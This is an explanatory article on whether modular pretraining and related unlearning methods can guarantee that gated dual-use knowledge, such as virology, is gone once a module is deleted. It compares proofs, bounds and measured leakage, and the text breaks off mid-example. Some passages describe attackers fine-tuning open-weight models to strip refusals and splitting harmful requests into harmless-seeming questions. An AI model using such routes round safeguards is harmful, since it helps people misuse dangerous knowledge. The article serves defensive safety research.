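# Can Modular Pretraining Guarantee That Gated Knowledge Is Absent?

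## What gated knowledge is, and three meanings of "absent"

Modular pretraining trains a language model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in one part of the model, which the developer can later switch off or delete. For example, a vaccine laboratory vetted by the developer could use a model with its virology part in place, while everyone else uses the same model with that part deleted. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives this arrangement as the aim of GRAM, a method AE Studio developed in collaboration with the AI developer Anthropic. GRAM is still research, and none of Anthropic's production models uses it, according to the company's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

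Gated knowledge is knowledge, such as virology, that should be available only while a particular part of the model is active. The public will want assurance that it is absent once that part is deleted. "Absent" could mean that the virology texts had no effect on the remaining model, that the remaining model matches one never trained on those texts, or that nobody can get virology out of the remaining model. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the others being true.

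### How a model comes to have a removable part

A language model is a function that takes in text and gives a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers, commonly billions of them. These start out random, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts real text. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1/100 gives a loss of 4.6.

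Training goes batch by batch. For a small batch of texts the program works out the gradient, that is, how fast the loss would change with each parameter, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write out this gradient update, which in simplified notation is

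w(t+1) = w(t) − η × g(t),

where w(t) stands for all the parameters after t steps, g(t) for the gradient averaged over the batch, and η for the step size. The rule that turns gradients into steps is the optimiser. Many optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients, so a batch goes on affecting steps well after its own turn.

Each training step starts from where the last one ended, so the effects of millions of texts are mixed together in the same numbers. Nobody can delete one paper from a trained model the way they would delete a row from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) starts from this difference in its critique of unlearning, the general name for attempts to remove data from a trained model.

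Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning is any shorter training afterwards. Companies fine-tune models to refuse certain requests, and an attacker who has a model's weights can fine-tune it to comply.

Modular pretraining is meant to limit how much knowledge from different kinds of data mixes in the same parameters. The developer reserves a set of parameters, called a module, for one category or source of data. Training texts that belong to a module are gated data, and the rest are core data. The parameters that stay in use when every module is off form the core. In GRAM, for instance, a module is a group of extra neurons in each layer, and virology text changes the virology module more freely than it changes the core. Ablation means switching off or deleting a module after training. It removes what the module's parameters contributed but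 leaves the core's parameters unchanged, so any influence the gated data had on the core, called leakage, remains.

### Removal and refusal

Virology is a dual-use subject because the same knowledge helps both vaccine makers and people who want to do harm. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system could both ask it in the same words. A safety system that sees only the text has to guess the user's intent, so it will refuse some legitimate users and answer some dangerous ones. Attackers can make wrong guesses more likely by splitting a plainly harmful request into a series of questions that each seem harmless.

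Wybitul's remedy is access control. The system refuses such questions by default, and users gain access to a category of knowledge by proving who they are, with an identity check for moderate risks and perhaps a biosafety certificate for high ones. Wybitul estimates that even a crude version, which required verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) contains similar proposals for cyber-security abilities, and the test used in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) includes a class of risky biology topics that SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to access. OpenAI already controls access to a whole model, the life-sciences model described in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), which eligible organisations can get through a trusted-access programme. Roland and colleagues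 object that such tiers are coarse, because a user gets either every ability or a model that is weaker in every area.

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request, and classifiers, which are separate screening programs, block suspicious questions and answers. Both leave the virology in the weights. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on variants of the same underlying model, some with biological safeguards and one without any. The safeguards can therefore be removed while the knowledge stays. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can often undo such protections cheaply and that users can often remove the classifiers altogether.

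AISI counts stringent filtering of the pretraining data among the most promising safeguards so far, though not necessarily a durable one. A filtered model is trained from scratch without the gated data. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, were trained without the text on dual-use biology that its filters caught. Filtering becomes expensive when a developer wants to switch subjects on and off independently. Each filtered model has a fixed set of abilities, so four subjects require 2⁴ = 16 models, each with its own pretraining run. Modular pretraining would supply all 16 from a single run, and the standard for judging each one is the corresponding filtered model.

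Wybitul had already sketched how modules might enforce the gate. An attacker who kept the virology module from switching on, to avoid the identity check, would also lose access to the virology knowledge. This works only to the extent that the knowledge is stored in that module and nowhere else.

Sources disagree somewhat about how good a standard the filtered model is. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models a gold standard for access control, and Wybitul writes that unauthorised knowledge is "physically absent" from them. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks. Leaving out a document does not guarantee that all the information a reader could have found in it is absent.

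### Three claims about the model that remains

Suppose that an invented virus, the Orrin virus, falls apart at 41 °C. One gated paper reports this directly, and no core paper does. But one core paper reports that the virus has a coat made of protein K, and another, on protein K in general, reports that the protein breaks down at 41 °C. Bogen and colleagues would call the virus's temperature limit latent information in the core data, because someone can derive it from those data even though it isn't stated there.

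C denotes the core data, G the gated data, and r the random choices of a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the batches. T(C, G, r) is the model that remains after the developer trains on both kinds of data and deletes the module.

*Data independence* means that the remaining model would be the same whatever the gated data had contained:

T(C, G, r) = T(C, G′, r) for every G, G′ and r.

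For example, if we replace the Orrin paper with one that gives 52 °C, or with a pudding recipe, and train again with the same random choices, every parameter of the core must come out exactly the same. Any difference counts as leakage, even if it is harmless. Computer-security researchers call this kind of property non-interference, which requires that changing protected inputs changes nothing an unauthorised user can observe. Since the claim concerns runs that never took place, it is about the training procedure, and no one can check it by inspecting a single finished model.

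*Retrain equivalence* means that nobody can tell the remaining model from a filtered one, either exactly or within a stated bound. Filtered models trained with different random choices have different parameters, so the comparison has to be between distributions, which describe how likely training is to produce each model. The definition of exact unlearning in *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) similarly requires the distribution of models after removal to equal the distribution of models that never trained on the removed data. Weaker versions, such as certified unlearning in privacy research, allow a gap of a stated size. In the Orrin case, suppose that filtered models combine the two core papers and answer "41 °C" six times in ten on average. Ablated models must then give that answer at the same rate. A rate of nine in ten would suggest that a trace of the gated paper remains, while one in ten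 would also break the equivalence because something must have suppressed the right answer.

*Incapability* means that nobody can raise the model's score on a stated task to a stated level within a stated budget for prompts, fine-tuning or both, whatever data the model was trained on. Here the task is to give the temperature at which the Orrin virus falls apart. An examiner may ask directly, ask for step-by-step reasoning, or fine-tune the model on facts about other viruses. If any method within the budget reliably produces 41 °C, the model is not incapable. The definition needs a budget because an examiner without one could fine-tune the model on the gated paper itself, and then hardly any working model would count as incapable. Roland and colleagues describe their own fixed fine-tuning budget as a model of a limited adversary, and they expect that an adversary with far more data or compute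 would recover part of the ability even from filtered models.

### How the claims relate

Exact data independence gives retrain equivalence, provided that nothing else changes. Independence must hold for every possible G, including an empty one, and when G is empty, T is a model trained on the core data alone. But the condition that nothing else changes is easy to break. If a run has a fixed number of steps and gated batches take up some of them, the filtered model trains on more core text. If the step size shrinks on a schedule that counts gated batches, removing those batches changes the size of the core's later steps. In both cases, the amount of gated data affected the core, even if the contents of the Orrin paper had no effect.

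The converse does not follow. A match with filtered models for the gated data that the developer used is no evidence about other gated data, and a match within a bound still allows a small influence. Even identical weights would not prove that the gated data had no influence, because Thudi and colleagues show that different datasets can lead training to the same parameters. They compare this to building a castle with identical Lego bricks borrowed from two friends, where no one can tell from the finished castle whose bricks were used. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, not for the parameters they produce.

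Neither data independence nor retrain equivalence guarantees incapability. In the Orrin case, a filtered model has never seen the gated paper and is itself the retrained reference, so it meets both conditions, yet it still answers 41 °C. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point. A model that never trained on tigers still needs the concepts "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can use them to define a tiger in the prompt. The paper therefore distinguishes unlearning for privacy from unlearning for content regulation. Exact unlearning is enough for someone who withdraws a medical record and wants the model to be as if the record had never been there, but it does not ensure that a model cannot help with a weapon.

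Incapability can also hold where the other two claims fail. Suppose the Orrin paper changed the core slightly, enough for the model to reproduce its journal's heading style but not enough to determine the temperature. Suppose also that the model is too small to connect the two core papers. Then the gated data influenced the model, the model differs from a filtered one, and nobody within the budget can extract the temperature from it. That is a good outcome for anyone worried only about misuse. Data independence still matters because it is the sort of property one can prove.

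### Proof, bound and measurement

A proof about a training procedure shows, from the definition of the procedure, that a claim holds for any data and any random choices. If gated batches never enter a calculation that sets a core parameter, data independence follows, and this can be known without testing a model. Retraining from scratch is the simplest case, and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) treats its exactness as trivial. But the proof covers only the procedure as written down. Records and audits are needed to establish whether a company ran that procedure on those files. Bogen and colleagues point out that an implementation can work reasonably well and still lose its guarantee because it departs from the theorem's assumptions. The proof also doesn't check whether the data was sorted correctly, so a virology paper misfiled among the core data counts as core data.

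A statistical bound limits the size of a difference or a rate, and it is only as good as the assumptions behind it. Suppose a model fails all of 300 questions that an examiner drew at random from a large pool. The examiner can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the model would succeed on less than 1 per cent of the pool, since a model with a 1 per cent success rate would fail all 300 with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This does not limit an attacker's success rate, because an attacker looks for a question that works instead of drawing questions at random. Bounds on the distance from a filtered model have a different problem. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) points out that definitions that use a retrained model as their anchor are generally not auditable. The retrained model is unknown, and the aim was usually to avoid training it.

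A benchmark result measures how well a particular model answered particular questions, given a certain amount of effort to elicit the answers. Researchers often use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber-security risks, for this. One reliable method of getting right answers within the budget is enough to refute a claim of incapability, but a long run of wrong answers shows only that those particular prompts did not work. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* describes empirical results as a helpful addition to a certificate of unlearning, but not enough alone, because privacy is often at stake.

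A measurement can provide evidence even about data independence if the gated data contain something that nobody could deduce. Suppose the Orrin paper had misprinted the temperature as 14 °C instead of 41 °C. If an ablated model answers 41, the two core papers may be the reason, but they cannot explain why it would consistently answer 14.

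## Exact independence through separate training

A test like the misprinted temperature can reveal a leak, but the gated paper may have left other traces that nobody thought to test for. To rule out every trace, the training procedure must keep gated text out of the core. Existing procedures all do this by training parts of the model separately. Privacy researchers arrived at the idea while looking for an efficient way to delete single records.

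### Deleting a record by retraining one shard

European law lets people ask a company to erase their data. The obvious way to do this for a trained model is to train it again without the record, which is very expensive if requests keep coming. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper procedure with the same guarantee, exact retrain equivalence. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

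1. Divide the N training examples at random into S shards, so that each example is in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no gradients, so an example can affect only the model for its own shard.
3. Within a shard, bring in the data in R slices. Train on slice 1 and save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters. Then train on slices 1 and 2 together, save again, and continue until all R slices are in use.
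4. To answer a query, run all S models and take a majority vote.

To delete an example, the company goes back to the checkpoint saved just before that example's slice was added and retrains that one model from there without the example. The other S − 1 models were never trained on the example, so they stay as they are.

If a million examples are split into 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on 49,999 examples instead of 999,999, about a twentieth of the work. Dividing each shard into slices saves a little more. With R slices per shard, a deletion repeats on average a fraction 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's training. With 50 slices that is 67 per cent, or about 3.4 per cent of the computation for a full run. More slices would hardly help, since nearly every deletion requires repeating the late stages of training, which take the longest because they use all the earlier slices as well as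 the new one.

The saving shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. If K randomly chosen people ask for deletion at the same time, the expected number of examples to retrain on, leaving slices aside, is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

With 20 shards, 8 deletion requests would require retraining on an expected 34 per cent of the data, 20 requests on 64 per cent and 60 requests on 95 per cent. This is why Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up disappears above about three requests per shard. They think this is acceptable for privacy requests, which they expect to concern roughly one record in a million.

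Deleting a whole subject, such as virology, requires much more retraining. If a developer shuffles 10,000 virology papers into 20 shards, the chance that a particular shard receives none of them is 0.95^10,000, which is less than one in 10^200. The first slice of every shard will almost certainly contain some too. The developer must therefore retrain all 20 models from scratch, which takes as much compute as training a filtered model.

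Instead of shuffling the data, Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the examples that people are most likely to delete into a few shards. They tested this for a hypothetical company with customers in three countries, where people request deletion at different rates. It reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy was 94.4 per cent instead of 95.7. A developer could go further and put all the virology in one shard. The model trained on that shard would effectively be a module, and deleting virology would mean dropping that model from the vote, with no retraining.

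But voting is a poor way to build a language model, since each voter would have to learn the language from its own fraction of the text. SISA already has this problem with images. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on two easy tasks, classifying shopping records and reading house numbers. It handled 8 deletions from the shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from the house numbers 2.45 times as fast. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs of a thousand kinds of object, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the correct label was missing from the model's five best guesses 19.45 percentage points more often. Bourtoule and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by starting all the shard models from one model they had already trained on other data, but the guarantee then covers only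 the data used after that shared start.

### Deletions chosen after seeing the model

SISA's guarantee also assumes that whoever chooses the deletions knows nothing about the shuffle's outcome. But people may well request deletion because of something the published model revealed, and *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung et al., 2021) shows that the guarantee can then fail completely.

Their example is a dataset with two copies of every item, which SISA splits at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right label for items it holds and "don't know" for all others. The majority vote is right when an item's two copies are in different shards, which is true for about two thirds of the items. If people then delete exactly the items that the vote got right, each remaining pair is in a single shard, and the vote is wrong on all the remaining data. Full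 retraining would split that data at random again and be right on about two thirds of it, so the unlearned model is easy to distinguish from a retrained one.

The same thing happens with neural networks. They tend to be overconfident about examples they trained on, so Gupta and colleagues guessed that each example belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of its label. They deleted the examples that seemed to come from half the shards and checked whether the models for those shards became less accurate than the others. That would happen half the time if deletion were equivalent to retraining, but the rate differed from one half on three standard image datasets.

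Gupta and colleagues also prove that the guarantee still holds if the company adds enough noise to what it publishes to hide the outcome of the shuffle. This is an application of differential privacy, which a later section explains. They concede that their bounds are too loose to be useful in most realistic settings, but modest noise during training stopped their own attack. Methods that use no randomness, or that draw it only after the request arrives, are not vulnerable.

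Modules avoid the problem in a different way. If the developer assigns texts to modules by subject before training, there is no shuffle to guess. Data independence is also a stronger property than equality of distributions because it holds for each set of random choices r separately, so it still holds when someone studies the model before deciding which module to delete. However, the developer can break it by choosing between runs. If the developer trains five cores with different random choices and keeps the one on which the virology module works best, that choice depends on the gated data, even though each core on its own is independent of it.

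### Non-interference for a model with many users

A developer with many modules must also decide which to use for each query, and that choice can leak information too. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) treat this as a computer security problem. One of their examples is a company that trains a coding assistant on all its internal code, although each engineer is allowed to read only some of it. The assistant should help each engineer as much as possible without revealing anything from code they aren't allowed to read.

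They divide the training data D into m security domains d₁ to d_m, and each user has an access policy a, the list of domains that the user may read. M_D(a, x) denotes the probabilities that a model trained on D gives to every possible output for the query x under that policy. The model satisfies non-interference for a if, for any two datasets D and D′,

d_j = d′_j for every j in a implies M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every x.

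Under this definition, if someone replaces every file the user may not read and trains again, the user sees no difference in any answer or its probability. The definition also covers where the model stops writing, since an observer could learn something from that.

Non-interference concerns a system's outputs, whereas data independence concerns its parameters. For a user with no modules, data independence implies non-interference, because identical parameters give identical outputs if the rest of the system is also the same. The reverse is not true, because the parameters could contain forbidden information that never affects the outputs. That may be acceptable while the company runs the model on its own computers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can examine the parameters directly.

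Tiwari and colleagues derive three requirements:

- **Isolated parameters.** Each domain's data may change only that domain's own module.
- **Secure gating.** The choice of modules for a query must not use anything that came from domains the user may not read.
- **Secure aggregation.** The same restriction applies to the weights with which the system combines the chosen modules.

The need for secure gating is easy to miss. In a mixture-of-experts model, a common design for large language models, each layer has many sub-networks called experts. A small trained function called a router scores every expert for each word fragment. The experts with the highest scores run, and the layer sums their outputs, using weights that depend on the scores. Developers usually train the router and the experts together on all the data.

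Suppose such a model has experts for virology, medicine and chemistry, and a user without access to virology asks about protein coats. After training on the gated Orrin paper, the router scores virology 3.0, medicine 1.2 and chemistry 0.9. If the training data had contained a pudding recipe instead of the paper, the scores would have been 1.0, 0.8 and 1.1. The system correctly excludes virology and runs the permitted expert with the highest score, which is medicine in the first case and chemistry in the second. The user's answer therefore depends on the contents of a gated paper, even though the virology expert never ran. The weights can leak information in the same way. If the system blocks the forbidden expert but still includes its score when normalising the weights, that score changes how much the permitted experts contribute.

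Tiwari and colleagues built a system to meet all three requirements. They froze two existing language models, GPT-2 and OPT, and trained an adapter, a small set of extra layers inside the frozen model, for each domain. By default, the system runs three adapters for each query. If the user names a domain, it chooses them using a table of how well each adapter predicts held-out text from that domain, skipping any the user may not access. Otherwise, it turns part of the user's text into a list of 768 numbers representing its content and compares this with the average list for each permitted domain. It then weights each adapter's predictions by how well that adapter has predicted the text so far. Every number in these calculations comes from the frozen model, the user's text or a permitted domain.

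A faster variant, meant for very large numbers of domains, does not quite satisfy the definition. It groups similar domains into clusters in advance and searches only the nearest cluster for each query. Tiwari and colleagues compute each cluster's centre from permitted domains alone, to keep forbidden ones from affecting the search. But they used all the domains to form the clusters. A forbidden domain that lies between two permitted ones could bring them into the same cluster, and this could change which adapters run. To satisfy the definition strictly, the system would have to cluster the domains separately for each access policy.

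Tiwari and colleagues measured accuracy by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. They used 50 Reddit forums as the domains for GPT-2 and 79 code repositories for OPT. Fifty domains allow 2⁵⁰ access policies, about a quadrillion, so they tested a random 500. With access to one forum, perplexity was on average 11.5 per cent lower than for the frozen model alone, and with access to all 50 it was about 38 per cent lower. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the forums together, without access controls, lowered it by 48 per cent. For code, the reductions were 44 to 62 per cent, depending on the programming language, compared with roughly 75 per cent for the unprotected model. The secure system added at most 1.9 per cent to the time an answer took and 13 per cent to the memory used on each processor, but it ran the three adapters on three processors at once, so it needed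 about three times the hardware.

### A proof for the frozen core

Isolated parameters are the most important requirement for a deleted module. A developer can get them simply by training the core on core data only, freezing it, and then training modules on top. Induction over training steps proves that such a core is data independent.

Let w(t) be the core's parameters after t steps, and o(t) everything else that carries over from one step to the next, such as the optimiser's running averages. Together they make up the state s(t). The batch b(t) depends only on the core data C and the random choices r. Each step applies a fixed rule U:

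s(t+1) = U(s(t), b(t), r).

Now compare two runs with the same C and r but different gated data, G and G′.

*Start.* The state s(0) depends only on r, so it is the same in both runs.

*Step.* Suppose s(t) is the same in both runs. The batch b(t) and the random choices are also the same, so U has the same inputs and gives the same s(t+1).

It follows that the two runs agree after every step, including the last core step n. The developer then freezes the core and trains the modules. Their gradients pass through the core's calculations, but no step changes w(n). Deleting the modules leaves exactly w(n), so

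T(C, G, r) = w(n) = T(C, G′, r).

This is data independence. Exact retrain equivalence also follows, because the core finishes training before the first gated batch, so the gated data cannot change the core's schedule or step count.

The same argument applies to each module. If the virology module trains on the frozen core with every other module off, its parameters depend only on C, r and the virology data. A user with access to the virology module but not the cyber-security module then has a model that is independent of the cyber-security texts, provided the gating and aggregation are secure.

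The proof is short because it assumes so much about the inputs. A few things could bring gated data in unnoticed:

- The tokeniser, which cuts text into word fragments, usually comes from statistics on a large sample of text. If that sample includes the gated papers, their vocabulary affects every core batch.
- Someone may choose the step size or the stopping point by looking at virology scores.
- Freezing has to cover everything the core uses, including any running averages that go on changing when the parameters do not.
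- A ready-made component, such as a model that turns documents into lists of numbers, carries the influence of whatever its makers trained it on.

Parallel hardware is a smaller problem for the proof. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that two runs on identical data can differ because processors finish in an unpredictable order. The proof can count that order as one of the random choices in r, but an auditor who repeats the run may get different parameters.

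### Three designs under the proof

Adapters on a filtered base are the simplest application. As a comparison for GRAM, Roland and colleagues trained a base model on core data only, then trained a separate low-rank adapter for each gated subject. A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W, without changing W itself. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 64 has about 524,000. Deleting the adapter restores W exactly. Each user's access level determines which adapter to load, so there is no router to train, and the parts are never tuned together. The base therefore meets the conditions of the proof. Each adapter was also trained on some core text to preserve general skills, which is harmless because the base was frozen. Roland and colleagues object that such adapters may be too small to learn a subject at the scale of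 pretraining. A later section compares the adapters' measured performance with GRAM's.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger modules. It is a mixture-of-experts model for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without sharing their data. It starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of public text. Each data owner takes a copy, adds one new expert next to the public one in every layer, freezes everything else, and trains the new expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data. Since every new expert learns to work alongside the same frozen public expert, the new experts work reasonably well together. Shi and colleagues found that experts trained without this shared public expert diverged too much to merge well.

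The router has one row of numbers per expert, and an expert's score is the product of its row with the current input. An owner first sets its expert's row by averaging numerical representations of 1,000 of its own documents, then trains the row and the expert together on its own data. Merging the model means stacking the rows. To delete an expert, the developer removes it and its row, and nothing that remains depends on that owner's data. In this form FlexOlmo meets the conditions of the proof, so Shi and colleagues are justified in claiming that removing a module guarantees that its data is removed.

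An optional last stage breaks the guarantee. After merging, the developer can tune all the router's rows together on public text. Although the text is public, the private data influence which documents are used, because each owner trains a classifier to tell its private documents from public ones and then picks the public documents that look most like the private ones. The private experts also run during this tuning, so their parameters enter the router's gradients. Even if the developer later deletes an expert and its row, the other rows have already changed in response to it. The developer would have to repeat the tuning without the deleted expert and the public documents its owner picked, or skip the tuning altogether. Skipping it lowers the average score only a little. In tests on 31 tasks, the public model averaged 42.4, FlexOlmo 51.3 without the joint tuning, and 52.4 with it.

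AdapterSwap's modules are secure, but its way of choosing them is not. In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) train one low-rank adapter for each group of documents on a frozen model. Withdrawing a document means retraining only its group's adapter. They tested the method on pages from 21 websites, using four existing models of about 7 billion parameters as the base. When they blocked the adapter for the right website, Llama-2's perplexity on that site's pages rose from 2.4 to 15.2, and Mistral's rose from 1.9 to 28.2.

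To choose an adapter, the system turns the query into a list of numbers and compares it with a statistical description of each group. Fleshman and colleagues fit this description on samples from all the groups at once, using a method that finds the directions in which the groups differ most. The system prevents a user from selecting a forbidden adapter, but the forbidden documents helped set the directions it uses to rank the permitted adapters. Those documents can therefore still affect the answer, as in the example of the protein coats. Fitting the description separately for each access policy, or comparing the query with one permitted group at a time as Tiwari and colleagues do, would prevent this with little extra effort.

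The base model is a more serious problem. Llama-2, Mistral and the others had already trained on enormous amounts of web text, and nobody had filtered the 21 websites out of it. Fleshman and colleagues write that, after a purge, the model has certainly lost access to the deleted data. This is true of the adapter, but the proof doesn't cover pages that the base model may have trained on, because it treats them as core data. The rise in perplexity after a purge doesn't show that the base model had never seen those pages either. Each adapter was trained on its own pages ten times, so removing it would raise perplexity a lot even if the base model had seen them once.

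### What separate training costs

The core learns nothing from the gated data, including harmless parts such as the general biochemistry, statistics and scientific English in virology papers. This loss matters less when there is less gated text. In the main experiment of Roland and colleagues on real dual-use subjects, the gated data amounted to only 1 per cent of the core data, so the core had plenty of other text to learn from. Separate training probably harms the modules' performance more, since each must learn its subject on top of a frozen core that never adapted to it.

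Modules trained separately also cannot learn from one another. Shi and colleagues measured the effect in a smaller test with four datasets. FlexOlmo without joint tuning averaged 46.7, while a mixture-of-experts model trained on all four datasets together averaged 51.5 but used about twice as much computation. With only as much computation as FlexOlmo, and therefore half the data, the joint model averaged 46.3. In this test, then, separate training lowered the average score for a fixed amount of data but not for a fixed amount of computation.

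In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) also object that the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of sources. FlexOlmo with seven added experts has 37 billion parameters, about 4.3 billion of them for each added expert. That growth is manageable for four dual-use subjects but infeasible for the case Ghosal and colleagues consider, in which any one of Wikipedia's 6 million articles might have to be removed.

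The proof also covers only correctly labelled data. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to take news articles out of their public text. Any article the classifier missed was used to train the core, and deleting the news module does not remove what the core learned from it. Even with perfect labels, a core can be good at a gated task. The public FlexOlmo model, with no news module, scored 76.0 out of 100 for continuing news stories, against 78.2 for the merged model before joint tuning. The public model also completed 0.1 per cent of a sample of mathematical documents it had not trained on almost word for word, apparently because some openings allow only one likely continuation.

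GRAM is designed to let the core learn from gated text, so the proof does not apply to it. In the dual-use experiment, each gated batch had a one-half probability of updating the core as well as its own module. At the first such update, the rule U takes gated text as an input, so the induction fails.

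## How methods with shared weights let gated data through

GRAM and several other methods train a single network on core and gated data together, and control which parameters each batch may change. The core can then learn useful things from gated text, such as general biochemistry. But gated text can reach the core by several routes. Some carry a lot of information and others only a few numbers, but any one of them invalidates the proof that covers a frozen core.

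Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the network uses its active parameters to turn a batch of text into predictions. In the backward pass, the training program computes a gradient for every active parameter from the errors in those predictions, and the optimiser uses these gradients to update the parameters. A developer can switch a module off in the forward pass, or mask (set to zero) some of the gradients in the backward pass. Unlike a switched-off module, a parameter with a masked gradient still affects the predictions, and so affects how much the other parameters have to change, even though it stays the same for that step.

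### How each method treats a batch

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the idea of masking gradients according to the data. They treat the network as a graph of calculations and give each connection a weight α, which can differ from one training example to the next. If v is a value inside the network, and the values u are those computed directly from it, then the gradient at v is

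g(v) = Σ α(v, u) × g(u) × ∂u/∂v,

where the sum runs over all the values u. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, the error signal stops at that connection. The forward pass does not change.

Cloud and colleagues used this in a procedure for removing knowledge, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They add new neurons to some layers of a model and train the whole model from scratch. For selected words in gated texts, they reduce or block updates to the original neurons in those layers. They then delete the new neurons and fine-tune the model briefly on core text to repair the damage. In their first test, on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the gated data were the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland.

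*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In each layer, the module consists of 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. When a batch is labelled as gated, the whole network runs, but the program sets the core's gradients to zero before the optimiser updates the weights. When a batch is labelled as core, the module is off. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual.

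SGTM masks the gradients of parameters, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, the values that neurons output. A neuron has incoming weights, which determine its activation, and outgoing weights, which pass the activation on. Masking the activation's gradient protects the incoming weights. But the gradient of an outgoing weight is the activation multiplied by an error signal that has not yet reached the mask, so gated text can still change the outgoing weights of neurons the mask was meant to protect.

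In GRAM, each layer adds together the outputs of its core neurons and any active modules. Roland and colleagues use two probabilities to control which parts learn from each batch. On a gated batch, the core and the subject's own module run. The module always learns, and the core learns with probability p_as, which was 0.5 in the 800-million-parameter model. On a core batch, the core runs and learns, and a randomly chosen module does too with probability p_cr, which was 0.2 in the same model. Including a random module is meant to make the core work equally well with modules on or off.

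*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) divides each layer's neurons into shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of "sink" neurons. Each document activates its own pseudo-random selection of sinks, and training updates everything active, without gradient masks. In NULLs, the "natively unlearnable" models that Ghosal and colleagues built a year later, the source determines the selection instead. Their Wikipedia experiment used 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks per layer, and an article's title determined which 100 sinks it activated in each layer. To remove an article, the developer stops using its selection or sets those neurons' parameters to zero. The shared neurons, attention layers and embeddings form the backbone, which corresponds to the core.

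| Method | Batch | Active in the forward pass | Updated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand, Route, Ablate | Gated (selected words) | Core and module | Module; core layers outside the chosen ones; the rest of the core little or not at all |
| Expand, Route, Ablate | Core or unlabelled | Core and module | Core and module |
| SGTM | Gated | Core and module | Module; normalisation layers; embeddings in one experiment |
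| SGTM | Core | Core | Core |
| SGTM | Unlabelled | Core and module | Core and module |
| GRAM | Gated | Core and the subject's module | Module; core with probability p_as |
| GRAM | Core | Core; one random module with probability p_cr | Everything active |
| GRAM | Unlabelled | Core and all modules | Core and all modules |
| NULLs | Any source | Backbone and the source's sinks | Backbone and the source's sinks |

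### Gated batches that update the core

Gated data reaches the core most directly when a gated batch updates the core's parameters. Gated text made up 1 per cent of the data for the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, but Roland and colleagues sampled virology, cyber-security and nuclear physics at three times their natural rate and Lisp code at four times. As a result, roughly 750 of about 23,500 training steps used gated text, and about half of those (some 380) updated the core in the ordinary way.

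Each of these updates also affects later steps. GRAM's optimiser, AdamW, keeps 90 per cent of its running average of past gradients at every step, so a gated gradient still has about a tenth of its original weight 22 steps later. GRAM's separate optimisers for the core and each module keep their averages apart, but this does not help once the core's average includes a gated gradient.

In NULLs the direct channel is always open. Each article updated the Wikipedia model's backbone seven times, once per pass over the data. In Expand, Route, Ablate, gated text also trains much of the core. It updates every layer outside the chosen ones, and its unselected words update the whole core. Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 word fragments in their largest language model, which had 700 million parameters. These included "virus", "genome" and "vaccine".

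SGTM comes closest to closing this channel for labelled text. However, Shilov and colleagues let all data update the normalisation layers, which rescale numbers inside the network. In an experiment that removed Spanish from a model of English and Spanish children's stories, they also made an exception for the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Both languages trained the embeddings because Spanish has many tokens that English lacks, and ablation leaves the embeddings in place.

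### Influence without a gradient

Masking every gated gradient would still not be enough. For example, suppose a model has one core parameter a and one module parameter b, and predicts a + b when both are active. Both start at 0. The right answer for core text is 1, and each step on core text moves a by half of the remaining error.

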